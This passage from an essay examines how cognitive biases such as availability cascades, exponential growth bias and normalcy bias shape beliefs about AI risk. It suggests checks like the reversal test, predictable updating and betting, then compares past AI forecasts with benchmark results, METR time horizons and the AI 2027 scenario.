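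Status quo bias arises partly because people give more weight to a loss than to a gain of the same size. Someone with this bias will notice the jobs and habits that AI may take away and overlook the cures it may bring. But the bias can also favour rapid AI progress, because people have grown used to it over several years and a treaty to slow it would be a change.

### How a claim spreads

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) explains how a whole society can acquire a false belief about a risk. In an availability cascade, people repeat a claim, which makes it easier to recall and so more plausible, and more people then repeat it. Some adopt the belief because they assume that others know more, while others keep their doubts to themselves because they want approval. Kuran and Sunstein call people who set out to start such a cascade, for selfish or unselfish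 reasons, "availability entrepreneurs."

Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built beside a canal that a chemical company had filled with more than 21,000 tons of waste. Heavy rain made the canal overflow in 1976, and local newspapers reported burnt children and black sludge. Lois Gibbs, a resident, read the stories, went door to door and organised protests. Officials produced figures showing no rise in leukaemia but did not explain them, and the figures meant nothing to frightened parents. In 1978 the state's health commissioner, Robert Whalen, announced a "great and imminent peril". People who questioned the evidence risked being accused of joining a cover-up. President Carter declared an emergency, hundreds of families moved out, and in 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up such sites. By 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion.

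Kuran and Sunstein cite several later studies that found no abnormal pattern of illness at Love Canal, and conclude that nobody ever proved a significant risk. Later reports have made the case less clear. Scott (2008), in *Former Residents Gather for 30th Anniversary of Love Canal Emergency Declaration*, reported that the state's preliminary findings showed higher rates of birth defects and of bladder and kidney cancer among former residents. But Reason's *Love Canal, Three Decades Later* interprets the state's 2009 results as showing no special tendency to early death, cancer or birth defects. The cascade happened in either case, because most people formed their beliefs long before anyone had reliable data.

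In *Availability Cascades*, the investor Marc Andreessen calls the concept the most important idea he has come across in 20 years, and introduces it with H. L. Mencken's remark that politicians keep the public alarmed with imaginary hobgoblins. Kuran and Sunstein are less one-sided. They think it can be quite rational for people who know little about a subject to follow others, and they say such campaigns often overcome public apathy about long-neglected problems. Enthusiasm can spread in the same way, as when investors buy AI shares because others are buying them.

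Agreement among experts is stronger evidence when they reached their views independently. Suppose an expert's warning is twice as probable if a danger is real as if it is not. If ten such experts reach the same view separately, their combined likelihood ratio is 2 to the tenth power, or 1,024. If nine of them merely trust the tenth, the ratio is still 2. The 1,200 employees who signed the open letter about automated AI research fall somewhere between these extremes, since they have first-hand knowledge but also talk to one another and read the same essays.

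### Biases toward calm

In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to predict growth in examples such as an air pollution index that stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years. Most of the answers were far too low. This index grows by a factor of about 2.7 a year, so five years later it would be about 22,000.

Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) summarise the earlier results in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*. If a series grows by a factor of e^b at each step (e is about 2.718), people continue it as if the factor were α·e^(βb), where α is 1 or slightly more and β is typically below 0.2. For the pollution index, b is 1, so with α = 1 and β = 0.2 a person would expect growth by a factor of only 1.22 a year and predict about 400 instead of 22,000. As the title indicates, giving people more data points did not improve their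 predictions.

Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people with scatterplots. The participants extended straight lines accurately but underestimated exponential growth when the points were noisy. Mathematical knowledge reduced the error, and so did a logarithmic scale, on which each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same amount and exponential growth appears as a straight line. Before trusting an impression of AI's pace, a person can therefore check it against such a chart. The chart doesn't show whether the growth will continue, and someone who has just learned about this bias may forget that real exponential growth eventually slows.

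Other people's calm can also mislead. In an experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, published in 1968, students filled in questionnaires as smoke entered the room. *Bystander Apathy* records that 75% of the students who were alone reported the smoke. When three students sat together, somebody reported it in only 38% of the groups. If each of the three had been as likely to report it as a student alone, the figure would have been 98%.

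In a third version the student sat with two actors told to ignore the smoke, and only one student in ten reported it. Weird Universe's *The Smoke-Filled Room* quotes the researchers' description of the other nine, who coughed, rubbed their eyes and waved the fumes away but kept filling in their questionnaires. One common explanation is that each person hopes somebody else will take responsibility. Another is that each sees the others sitting calmly and concludes that nothing is wrong, without realising that the others are drawing the same conclusion from them.

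People in groups are not always as passive as they were in the experiment. Skeptoid, a podcast about popular myths, describes a later study of video footage of public conflicts in three places. Somebody intervened about 90% of the time, and intervention was most likely when the most people were present. The results may differ because a fight is unmistakable, while the smoke in the experiment could have been steam. The signs of danger from AI are also ambiguous, since experts disagree about what they mean. A person who thinks AI must be safe because her colleagues seem relaxed can check whether any of them has looked into the risks.

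Normalcy bias is the tendency to assume that life will go on as usual despite a warning. The sociologist Thomas Drabek interviewed families who had to leave their homes when a flood approached Denver in 1965. Many did not believe the warning at first, whoever gave it, and looked for confirmation before they left. Such disbelief is usually right, and a person who has never lived through a disaster has no memory of it being wrong.

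Wanting to keep a job or an investment can have a similar effect. In the 1990s Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues gave people the file of a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident and randomly assigned them to represent the injured rider or the driver he was suing. Both groups then guessed what a judge had awarded, with a cash prize for accuracy. Those on the rider's side guessed nearly $15,000 more on average. In a follow-up, the gap was much smaller when people learned their side only after reading the file. This suggests that an interest affects how people take in evidence, not just what they say about it. An engineer who owns shares in an AI company may well read reassuring news more generously than a campaigner whose salary depends on public concern.

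### What researchers have measured about AI

Most of these experiments had nothing to do with AI, and few researchers have measured the same effects on people's views of it. The closest study is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). In three online experiments, more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain saw headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, about its present harms, or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which already worried them more.

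The availability heuristic would produce the rise in concern, but so would learning, because a headline can contain information new to a participant. To separate the two, a researcher would have to show people vivid stories that they already knew to be fictional.

The experiments count against the popular objection that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already doing. The objection could still hold for institutions, because, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out, the results leave open whether such talk diverts funding or regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs the objection step by step and questions several of its causal claims. For example, critics say that talk of existential risk brought hype and investment to AI, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment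 and the faster development then made more people worry. Even if the objection is sound and discussing the risk does harm, the risk itself could be just as large.

People who want more concern about AI also use psychology to explain why others disagree. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) attribute the public's weak response to extinction warnings partly to exponential growth bias and partly to a reluctance to think about death. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rises when the harm is close to daily life, such as losing a job. However, people might also respond weakly because they have considered extinction and find it improbable, and a test of messages can't rule that out.

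### The debunking argument

Each side can therefore explain the other's view without discussing AI. Such an explanation shows that a belief is unjustified only if it establishes that the bias causes the person's belief, that the bias would produce the belief about as often whether or not it was true, and that the person has no other good evidence for it.

Someone who relies only on a thermometer stuck at 30 degrees has no reason to think that the room is warm, because it would also show 30 degrees in a cold room. If she is also sweating, she has other evidence, and the argument fails on the third point.

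Most debunking arguments about the worry over AI fail to establish all three points. Dread, for instance, partly tracks the truth, since people rightly dread nuclear weapons more than bicycles. People also recall frequent events more easily, so the availability heuristic works well enough for them to keep using it. A debunking argument is stronger against someone who can name no evidence except what everybody around her says, because a cascade can spread a false claim as easily as a true one.

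The same argument applies to calm. If people underestimate exponential growth and are reassured by how calm others seem, many of them would feel calm even if AI were dangerous, so their calm is poor evidence that AI is safe. A critic who dismisses alarm because it has psychological causes must accept this too.

Counting the biases on each side cannot settle the matter either. Even if four biases increase fear and four reduce it, their combined effect is unknown, because nobody has measured how strongly each affects opinions about AI. If both fear and calm can be discredited as products of bias, a person can no longer use her feelings as a guide and is left with the evidence about AI itself.

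### The bias blind spot

Looking inside oneself for signs of bias hardly works. In 2002 the psychologists Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross described several biases to people, most of whom said they were less prone to them than the average American. In another of their studies, participants who had rated themselves above average on various qualities then read that people tend to do this. Only about a quarter conceded that they had rated themselves too highly. Most insisted that their ratings were accurate, and some thought they had been too modest.

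Pronin named this the bias blind spot. People judge whether somebody else is biased by looking at what that person does, but they judge themselves by searching their own thoughts for a biased motive. Since most biases work outside awareness, they find none. In 2012 Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich found that people who did better on tests of cognitive ability had, if anything, a slightly larger blind spot.

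People who misjudge exponential growth also don't notice their error. Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, paid participants for good answers and found that they still strongly overestimated their own accuracy.

Feeling reasonable is almost no evidence of being unbiased, because biased people feel just as reasonable as unbiased ones. Trying harder to be fair doesn't help much either. In a 1984 experiment, Charles Lord and his colleagues gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same studies of whether it deters murder. People who were told to be as objective as possible still favoured the research that supported their own side. The bias largely disappeared among people who were told to consider, at each step, whether they would have judged a study's methods the same way if its results had been the opposite. That instruction worked because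 it gave people something definite to do, and the checks that follow do the same.

### The reversal test

The philosophers Bostrom and Ord designed the reversal test to detect status quo bias. A person who thinks it would be bad to increase something asks whether it would also be bad to decrease it. If she thinks it would, she is claiming that the present value is better than any value near it. Very few possible values can have that property, so she needs a reason to think the present one does. Without a reason, status quo bias is a likely explanation for her view.

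"The Reversal Test" examines status quo bias in judgements about human intelligence. Many people think that raising everybody's intelligence would make the world worse, but hardly anyone wants to lower it, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the current level were exactly right.

In the dispute about AI, the quantity is the speed of progress. Most worried people pass the test because they object to faster progress and would welcome slower progress. The test is harder for somebody who thinks that speeding AI up would be reckless and slowing it down would be a disaster. That person has to explain why today's speed is the right one, since it comes from companies competing for customers and investors, not from an effort to find the pace lawmakers can most easily follow.

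A person can pass the test by giving a good reason to keep things as they are. Bostrom and Ord accept that the cost of switching may outweigh the benefit, as it might if the United States adopted the metric system. An opponent of slowing AI could argue that enforcing a slowdown would require intrusive inspections in several countries. Bostrom and Ord also accept the argument that a change is too risky if it could do much more harm than good. They admit that the test is less informative about large changes, so it is more useful for judging a proposal to slow AI by a tenth than a proposal to stop it.

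A second thought experiment, the double reversal test, sets aside the drawbacks of the transition. To adapt it to AI, suppose an earthquake destroys most of the world's chip factories, AI progresses at half its former speed for ten years, and everyone gets used to this. The factories are now ready to reopen. Should governments keep half of them closed? Someone who answers no prefers the faster pace even when the slower one is the status quo, so status quo bias does not explain her opposition to a slowdown. Someone who answers yes has a reason to support a slowdown today, unless she thinks the drawbacks of the transition are too great.

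The test doesn't detect any other bias. A person who fears all new technology would prefer slower progress at any speed, so she passes easily. She can also try to name a speed at which she would stop objecting. If no speed would satisfy her, her objection is to AI itself and has little to do with its pace.

### Writing down what would lower the worry

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on risks from AI, recalls a worried man who would accept evidence as grounds for concern but only theoretical arguments as grounds for comfort. Carlsmith uses him as an example of how not to reason. If an event would raise someone's worry, its failure to happen should lower the worry, at least slightly, and the absence of an event that would have been reassuring should raise it.

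Suppose a woman thinks there is a 60% chance that institutions are falling dangerously behind AI. She decides in advance that she would be reassured if, within two years, a regulator found a serious fault in an AI system before its developer did. She gives this a 40% chance if institutions are keeping up and 10% if they are not. Her estimate should then fall to 27% if it happens and rise to 69% if two years pass without it. She has a 22% chance of the first result and a 78% chance of the second, and the average of the two estimates, weighted by those chances, is the 60% she started with.

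The written list prevents her from deciding afterwards that the event was unimportant. But she might unintentionally list only things that will never happen, or describe them so vaguely that she can always deny that they have. She can reduce the first problem by writing down a probability for each event, and the second by asking someone who disagrees with her to judge the result. The list will still omit any development that nobody thought of.

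### Carlsmith's argument about future worry

By the same arithmetic, a person who expects, on average, to be more worried about AI later should be more worried now. The probability she assigns today should equal the average of the probabilities she might assign later, each weighted by how likely she is to reach it.

In an example Carlsmith wrote before GPT-6 existed, a person gives an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". She will put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 50% if it is, and at 10% if it is not. Her probability today should therefore be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, which is 42%. But if she is asked for a number while GPT-6 is still distant and abstract, she may well say 10%.

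The rule also limits how much a person can expect her worry to grow. She should give no more than a 50% chance that her probability will ever double, and no more than a 10% chance that it will rise tenfold. If she puts the risk at 1% and thinks it more likely than not that she will reach 2%, those futures alone contribute more than 1% to the average, so her present figure is too low. The same limit applies to a sceptic who wants the argument to be academically respectable before he takes it seriously. He might put the risk below one in a thousand, but say he would raise it to more than 1% if a leading journal published the argument. If he gives publication a 10% chance, his estimate should already be above one in a thousand.

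Carlsmith caught himself in the same way. In 2021 he put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Together these figures implied that if he faced such systems, he would put the risk at only about 8%. He realised he would be much more frightened than that, and soon more than doubled his estimate. He thinks he had kept expecting normality at a gut level even after he accepted the argument intellectually.

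People often misunderstand the rule as forbidding any predictable change of mind. Carlsmith gives the example of people in a boat on a river, with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. Any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, they will pass a sign saying so in one mile. They will probably see no sign, and their estimate of the risk will then rise to 10%. This predictable rise is legitimate because it is small and a sign would have lowered the estimate to zero.

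The argument also assumes that the future self judges better. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that she will think a crash is much more likely once she is on the plane, but she should not adopt that estimate today. Carlsmith usually trusts his future self about AI, because that self will have seen more, but he calls this a matter of judgement. The rule applies equally to pessimists. A person who is 99.99% certain of doom should think there is less than a 1% chance that her confidence will ever fall to 99%.

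### Stating the other side's case

A person can also write down the opposing argument and show it to someone who holds it. If that person agrees that it states their view, the writer has at least understood the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject a worried person's claim that her opponents consider AI harmless, because they expect real harm but think AI will spread slowly enough to leave time to deal with much of it. Most worried people would likewise reject a sceptic's claim that they believe in killer robots.

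This check can fail because people can describe an argument accurately without giving it any weight. When Babcock and her colleagues tested a version of it in their lawsuit experiment, writing the best possible essay for the opponent did not bring the two sides' estimates closer. Listing the weaknesses of one's own case did, and the pairs who did this almost always settled. A worried person should therefore also list the weakest points in the case for worry, and her opponent should do the same for his own case.

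### Betting

A bet forces a person to state a probability and makes it expensive to exaggerate. Someone who says a disaster has a 40% chance should be glad to pay $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if it happens. If she hesitates, her real estimate may be lower.

The most serious predictions are the hardest to bet on, because nobody can collect after human extinction. The economist Bryan Caplan and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky found a partial solution in 2017. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 upfront, and Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity still existed at the start of 2030. This amounts to a 13-year loan at about 5.5% interest a year above inflation. A person might accept such terms because he expects the world to end or because he needs money, so the bet is weaker evidence of his beliefs than it seems.

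It is easier to bet on a nearer, smaller event, such as whether a given kind of accident will happen by a given date. Even then, the stakes may be too low to matter to either side, and two people who share the same bias will find nothing to bet on.

### One person's estimate

Marta, an invented teacher, thinks AI is advancing too fast to control. To make her worry checkable, she estimates the chance that, by the end of 2030, AI agents that nobody stops in time will do at least $100 billion of damage in a single incident. This is a smaller version of Amodei's near-term example. Her first estimate is 40%.

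She lists her reasons and finds they come from seven articles, five of them about the same attack on Hugging Face, so she counts the attack once. Then she tries the reversal test and passes, since she would welcome slower progress. But when she considers what speed would satisfy her, she remembers that she was just as alarmed in 2019, when chatbots could barely hold a conversation. Her alarm has not followed the pace of AI, so she discards the 40% and builds a new estimate from parts.

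She gives an 80% chance that AI agents will be much more capable by 2028. She puts the chance of the incident at 15% if they are and 5% if they aren't, so her total is 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 5%, or 13%. She then follows Carlsmith and imagines the start of 2029, with such agents at work in every office and no disaster so far. She suspects she would put the chance at 30%, not 15%. She already knows that her gut reactions tend towards alarm, so she gives this one only some weight and raises the 15% to 20%, which brings her total to 17%.

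Her brother-in-law Tom, who works in computer security at a bank, thinks the idea is overblown. Marta writes that he expects AI attacks to be rare, and he tells her this is not his view. He expects many attacks, but thinks companies will restore their systems from backups before the damage approaches $100 billion. He points out that NotPetya, malicious software released in 2017, did about $10 billion of damage. Marta had not realised how much larger $100 billion was. She lowers her two conditional figures to 10% and 2%, which gives a total of about 8%.

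Tom offers to sell her, for $8, a ticket that pays $100 if the incident happens. She would gladly buy it, and would still be tempted at $12, but partly because she would like some money if things went badly, so she settles on a probability of 10%. She also writes down what would change her mind. She thinks an AI incident costing at least $10 billion by the end of 2028 has a 40% chance if the larger one is coming and a 10% chance if it is not. She will raise her estimate to about 31% if such an incident happens and is not itself the larger one, and lower it to about 7% if none happens.

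Tom's first estimate of the risk was 1%. He agrees with Marta that much more capable agents are 80% likely, so his estimate implied a risk of little more than 1% even in a world full of them. When he imagines defending his bank in that world, he can't honestly put the risk below 5%, so he raises his overall estimate to 4%. Marta is still nearly as anxious as when she started, but her estimate and Tom's are now 10% and 4%, instead of 40% and 1%.

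## Has AI advanced faster than people expected?

Marta and Tom agreed on one number, an 80% chance that AI agents will be much more capable by 2028. The speed premise is the easiest of the four to test, because thousands of people have written down what they expected AI to do and by when. These records are better evidence than memory. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports an expert panel's view that few people predicted where AI would be today, but that impression is hard to check.

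The median in a written forecast is the value that the forecaster thinks the result is equally likely to land above or below. If she is well calibrated, about half of the results will be higher than her medians, so only a long run of results above them suggests that she expected too little.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with what happened in the eighteen months after March 2025. The forecasts came from superforecasters (people with a top record in forecasting tournaments, usually on geopolitical questions), AI researchers, company heads, the general public and Todd himself. In March 2025 he had published an article arguing that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, and critics accused him then of believing the companies' hype. He now thinks the article was too cautious.

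| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
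| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |

FrontierMath consists of problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days, and LiveCodeBench Pro consists of hard programming problems. Todd had expected higher scores on both than most people did. He forecast a FrontierMath score of 97% for 2030, and AI came close to that more than three years early.

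Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a charity that encourages people to work on risks from AI, and he chose which forecasts to review, so his selection may be biased. But many of the forecasts come from a panel that he didn't design. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes this panel, known as LEAP, which has 339 experts, including much-cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers. Every month, the Forecasting Research Institute asks these experts, and separate groups of superforecasters and ordinary Americans, for numerical forecasts. Narayanan, who thinks of AI as a normal technology, co-authored the paper, so the project is not just the work of people alarmed about AI.

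In 2025 the median expert on the panel expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts thought the score would reach 90% by 2030, but it passed 90% in 2026.

Some of the other misses are less impressive than they look. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted a score of 14% on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% almost as soon as the survey closed. That meant solving five of only 15 problems, and earlier models had solved three between them.

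Not every LEAP figure is a direct forecast, either. Murphy and colleagues report that the average expert sees a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) points out that the panellists estimated what percentage of the panel would choose that description in 2030. An expert certain of rapid progress could still answer 23% if she expected most of her colleagues to deny it.

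### Time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks these systems can do. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then give AI systems the same tasks. The longer a task takes a person, the less often the AI succeeds. METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, called the system's 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times out of five, and is always shorter.

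A system with a time horizon of three hours may finish a task in minutes, and it can't necessarily do three hours of any given job.

The 50% horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). For 2025 alone, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a doubling time of roughly 3.5 months. At the first rate, the horizon grows by a factor of about 3.3 in a year, and at the second, by a factor of nearly 11.

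When LEAP asked about this measure on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was an hour and a half. The panel's experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). (Todd's date of April seems to refer to the model, not METR's report.) Todd had predicted six hours by the end of the year, and in October he thought that was on track.

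### A famous problem in mathematics

Forecasters were most wrong about mathematics. In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when AI would be able to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The median answer was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd also reports that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

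VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that an earlier round of the survey, in 2023, had put such a solution 27 years away, in about 2050. Another year of progress had therefore not brought the researchers' estimate any closer.

The LEAP experts did better. In August and September 2025, they gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). One result is not enough to show that the experts were badly calibrated. Todd put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027 and calls his estimate "woefully off". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted AI's sudden progress in mathematics. When he did so in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

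The researcher survey has known weaknesses. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at leading AI venues, and about one in ten replied. AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake. Because the leading AI companies now publish less, their staff are probably underrepresented, and they may have known things that other researchers did not.

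The wording of the question also greatly affects the answers. The researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines are as likely as not to do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation, although an occupation would seem to be a collection of tasks. Nobody should take either year literally, but the changes between surveys are informative because the question about tasks stayed the same. The median was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. By Carlsmith's rule, someone who expects to keep moving a date closer should have moved it already. Four surveys are too few to prove that the researchers broke this rule, but the researchers seem to have been repeatedly surprised.

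### Forecasts from 2022

Forecasts made before ChatGPT became famous are a harder test. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and experts answered 172 questions, mostly related to threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines the 38 questions with known answers. Four were about AI's performance on tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), QuALITY (questions about long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The participants gave these probabilities to the results that then occurred:

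| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, the chance of all four would be about 3 in 100,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But all four depended on the same advances in language models, so it is fairer to count them as one large surprise than as four separate ones. The same applies to several of the mathematical results in Todd's review.

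The forecasters who were too cautious about AI were too hopeful about green technology, which suggests that they don't underestimate every new technology. They thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would be much cheaper by 2024 than it was. The experts also expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

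Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

Forecasters had underestimated AI progress before this tournament. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) traces such underestimates back to 2021, when the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran forecasting contests on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. But some earlier forecasts held up better. In 2016, experts predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and in 2023 Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their predictions "just right" overall.

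### Forecasts that ran too high

Todd found that the heads of AI companies erred in the other direction, by being slightly too optimistic. He thinks anyone who expected what they promised within six months to take six to eighteen months would have done pretty well.

A different way of scoring forecasts gives a much worse result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website, logs the most prominent public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had graded five of its eleven predictions and judged only one correct. The four failures were Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that AI would outperform radiologists within five years. The success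 was Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters of 2022 had given that event a 2.3% chance.

A reader would conclude that AI is overhyped from the ledger alone, and the opposite from Todd's review alone. Much of the difference comes from how the forecasts were picked. Predictions usually become prominent by being extreme, so a list of prominent predictions will contain many that were too early. LEAP asks everyone on its panel the same question and records the dull answers as well as the exciting ones.

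The two also treat lateness differently. Suppose a company head says in January 2025 that AI will do something by July, an expert says 2030, and AI does it in January 2026. The ledger would record a miss for the company head, who was wrong by six months, and would probably never have listed the expert, who was wrong by four years.

Hinton's prediction is also hard to judge because he combined a claim about what AI could do with advice to stop training radiologists. The AI Forecast Ledger graded him on the number of radiologists in the United States, which rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That increase refutes his advice, but it is weaker evidence about AI's skill at reading scans, because a hospital may need radiologists for other work or be slow to adopt the software. Musk's prediction, by contrast, was about capability alone, and it failed.

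The more methodical records fall in between. The State of AI Report (2026), which publishes about ten predictions a year and grades them publicly, counts 33 of its 69 as fully correct. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) grades eight predictions from a 2024 essay that forecast human-level AI by 2027. It finds three on track, one clearly wrong and four that nobody can settle yet.

#### The score of AI 2027

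*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI takes over AI research within about two and a half years. Many readers thought it absurdly fast. Because the scenario gave dated figures, the project could later compare its pace with that of real progress. In February 2026, the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put real progress at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* put it at between 70% and 90%. At 75%, events that take a year in the scenario take sixteen months in reality.

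This is a self-assessment, and the August figure leaves out some older predictions, so the rise from 65% may be partly due to the change in method. The assessment also lists errors. China has not merged its AI projects as predicted, and AI companies are less secure than assumed. The scenario's revenue forecast for the largest AI company in September 2026 was too low, at $38 billion a year, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion. Even so, the scenario, which seemed wild in 2025, has turned out closer to events than most of the sober forecasts.

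#### People who expected a lot

Forecasters who already believed in rapid progress were nearly right about 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, recruited largely through a newsletter on AI, half of whom expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were too high on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs (88% forecast, 80.9% actual), and too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills (62% forecast, 82% actual). They expected three leading companies to reach a combined revenue rate of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

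The survey's timing helped the forecasters, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. The model scored 24% on FrontierMath. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that this already exceeded earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025.

Individual forecasters have been wrong in both directions. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in that survey, judged that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores in 2025 and much too pessimistic about revenue. She made new forecasts in January 2026, and a month later she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) that the ones about software already felt much too conservative. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) shows that a forecaster at the AI safety organisation became less confident during 2025 that progress would be very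 fast. The forecaster was then surprised by how good the models of early 2026 were.

Most of these people were also overconfident. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked readers for ranges they were 90% confident would contain the answer. On one question, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could be right. People who expected human-level AI soon were as overconfident as people who expected progress to stall.

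### Why the forecasts were too low

Todd says he erred mainly because AI progress sped up in 2024 and, in early 2025, he could not tell whether the faster trend would last or give way to the older one. He often chose a figure about halfway between the two, but the faster trend continued.

When growth is exponential, a forecast that splits the difference between a slower and a faster trend will be far too low if the faster one holds. Suppose AI can do one-hour tasks today. In eighteen months, it could do tasks of about 6 hours if that length doubles every seven months, or about 35 hours if it doubles every 3.5 months. A forecaster who assumes a doubling time midway between them, 5.25 months, will predict about 11 hours, less than a third of what the faster trend would produce. Her forecast may still have been justified, because a year of faster growth can turn out to be temporary.

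The other reason is how people read benchmark scores. A rise from 2% to 4% doubles the score, and Todd says he should have seen it as the same size of step as a rise from 10% to 20%. It is natural to look instead at the two points gained and expect the next step to add two more.

Scores cannot keep doubling because they stop at 100%, so it helps to think in odds, which have no upper limit. A score of 2% means odds of 1 to 49 that the model solves a problem. If the odds double every three months, the score rises to about 4% after three months, 25% after a year and 84% after two years. Someone who expected the score to keep rising by two points every three months would have predicted 18% after two years. Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants made this mistake with the pollution index, and it is most tempting when a new benchmark is still hard and scores are close to zero.

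He also expected a larger gap between solving problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. By the end of 2025 he had corrected for the trend and the scale, and he reports that his forecasts have been more accurate since. The LEAP panel's forecasts for METR's time horizon in spring 2026 suggest that many other people had not made the same corrections.

### Do benchmarks measure what matters?

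A sceptic can accept all these numbers and reply that they are only test scores. Companies train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, and test questions leak into the training data. Leading benchmarks also often become too easy within two years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones and became an audit of the evidence. It argues that a predicted date means little unless the target is precise, the measurements are comparable over time and the forecast allows for changes in the tests.

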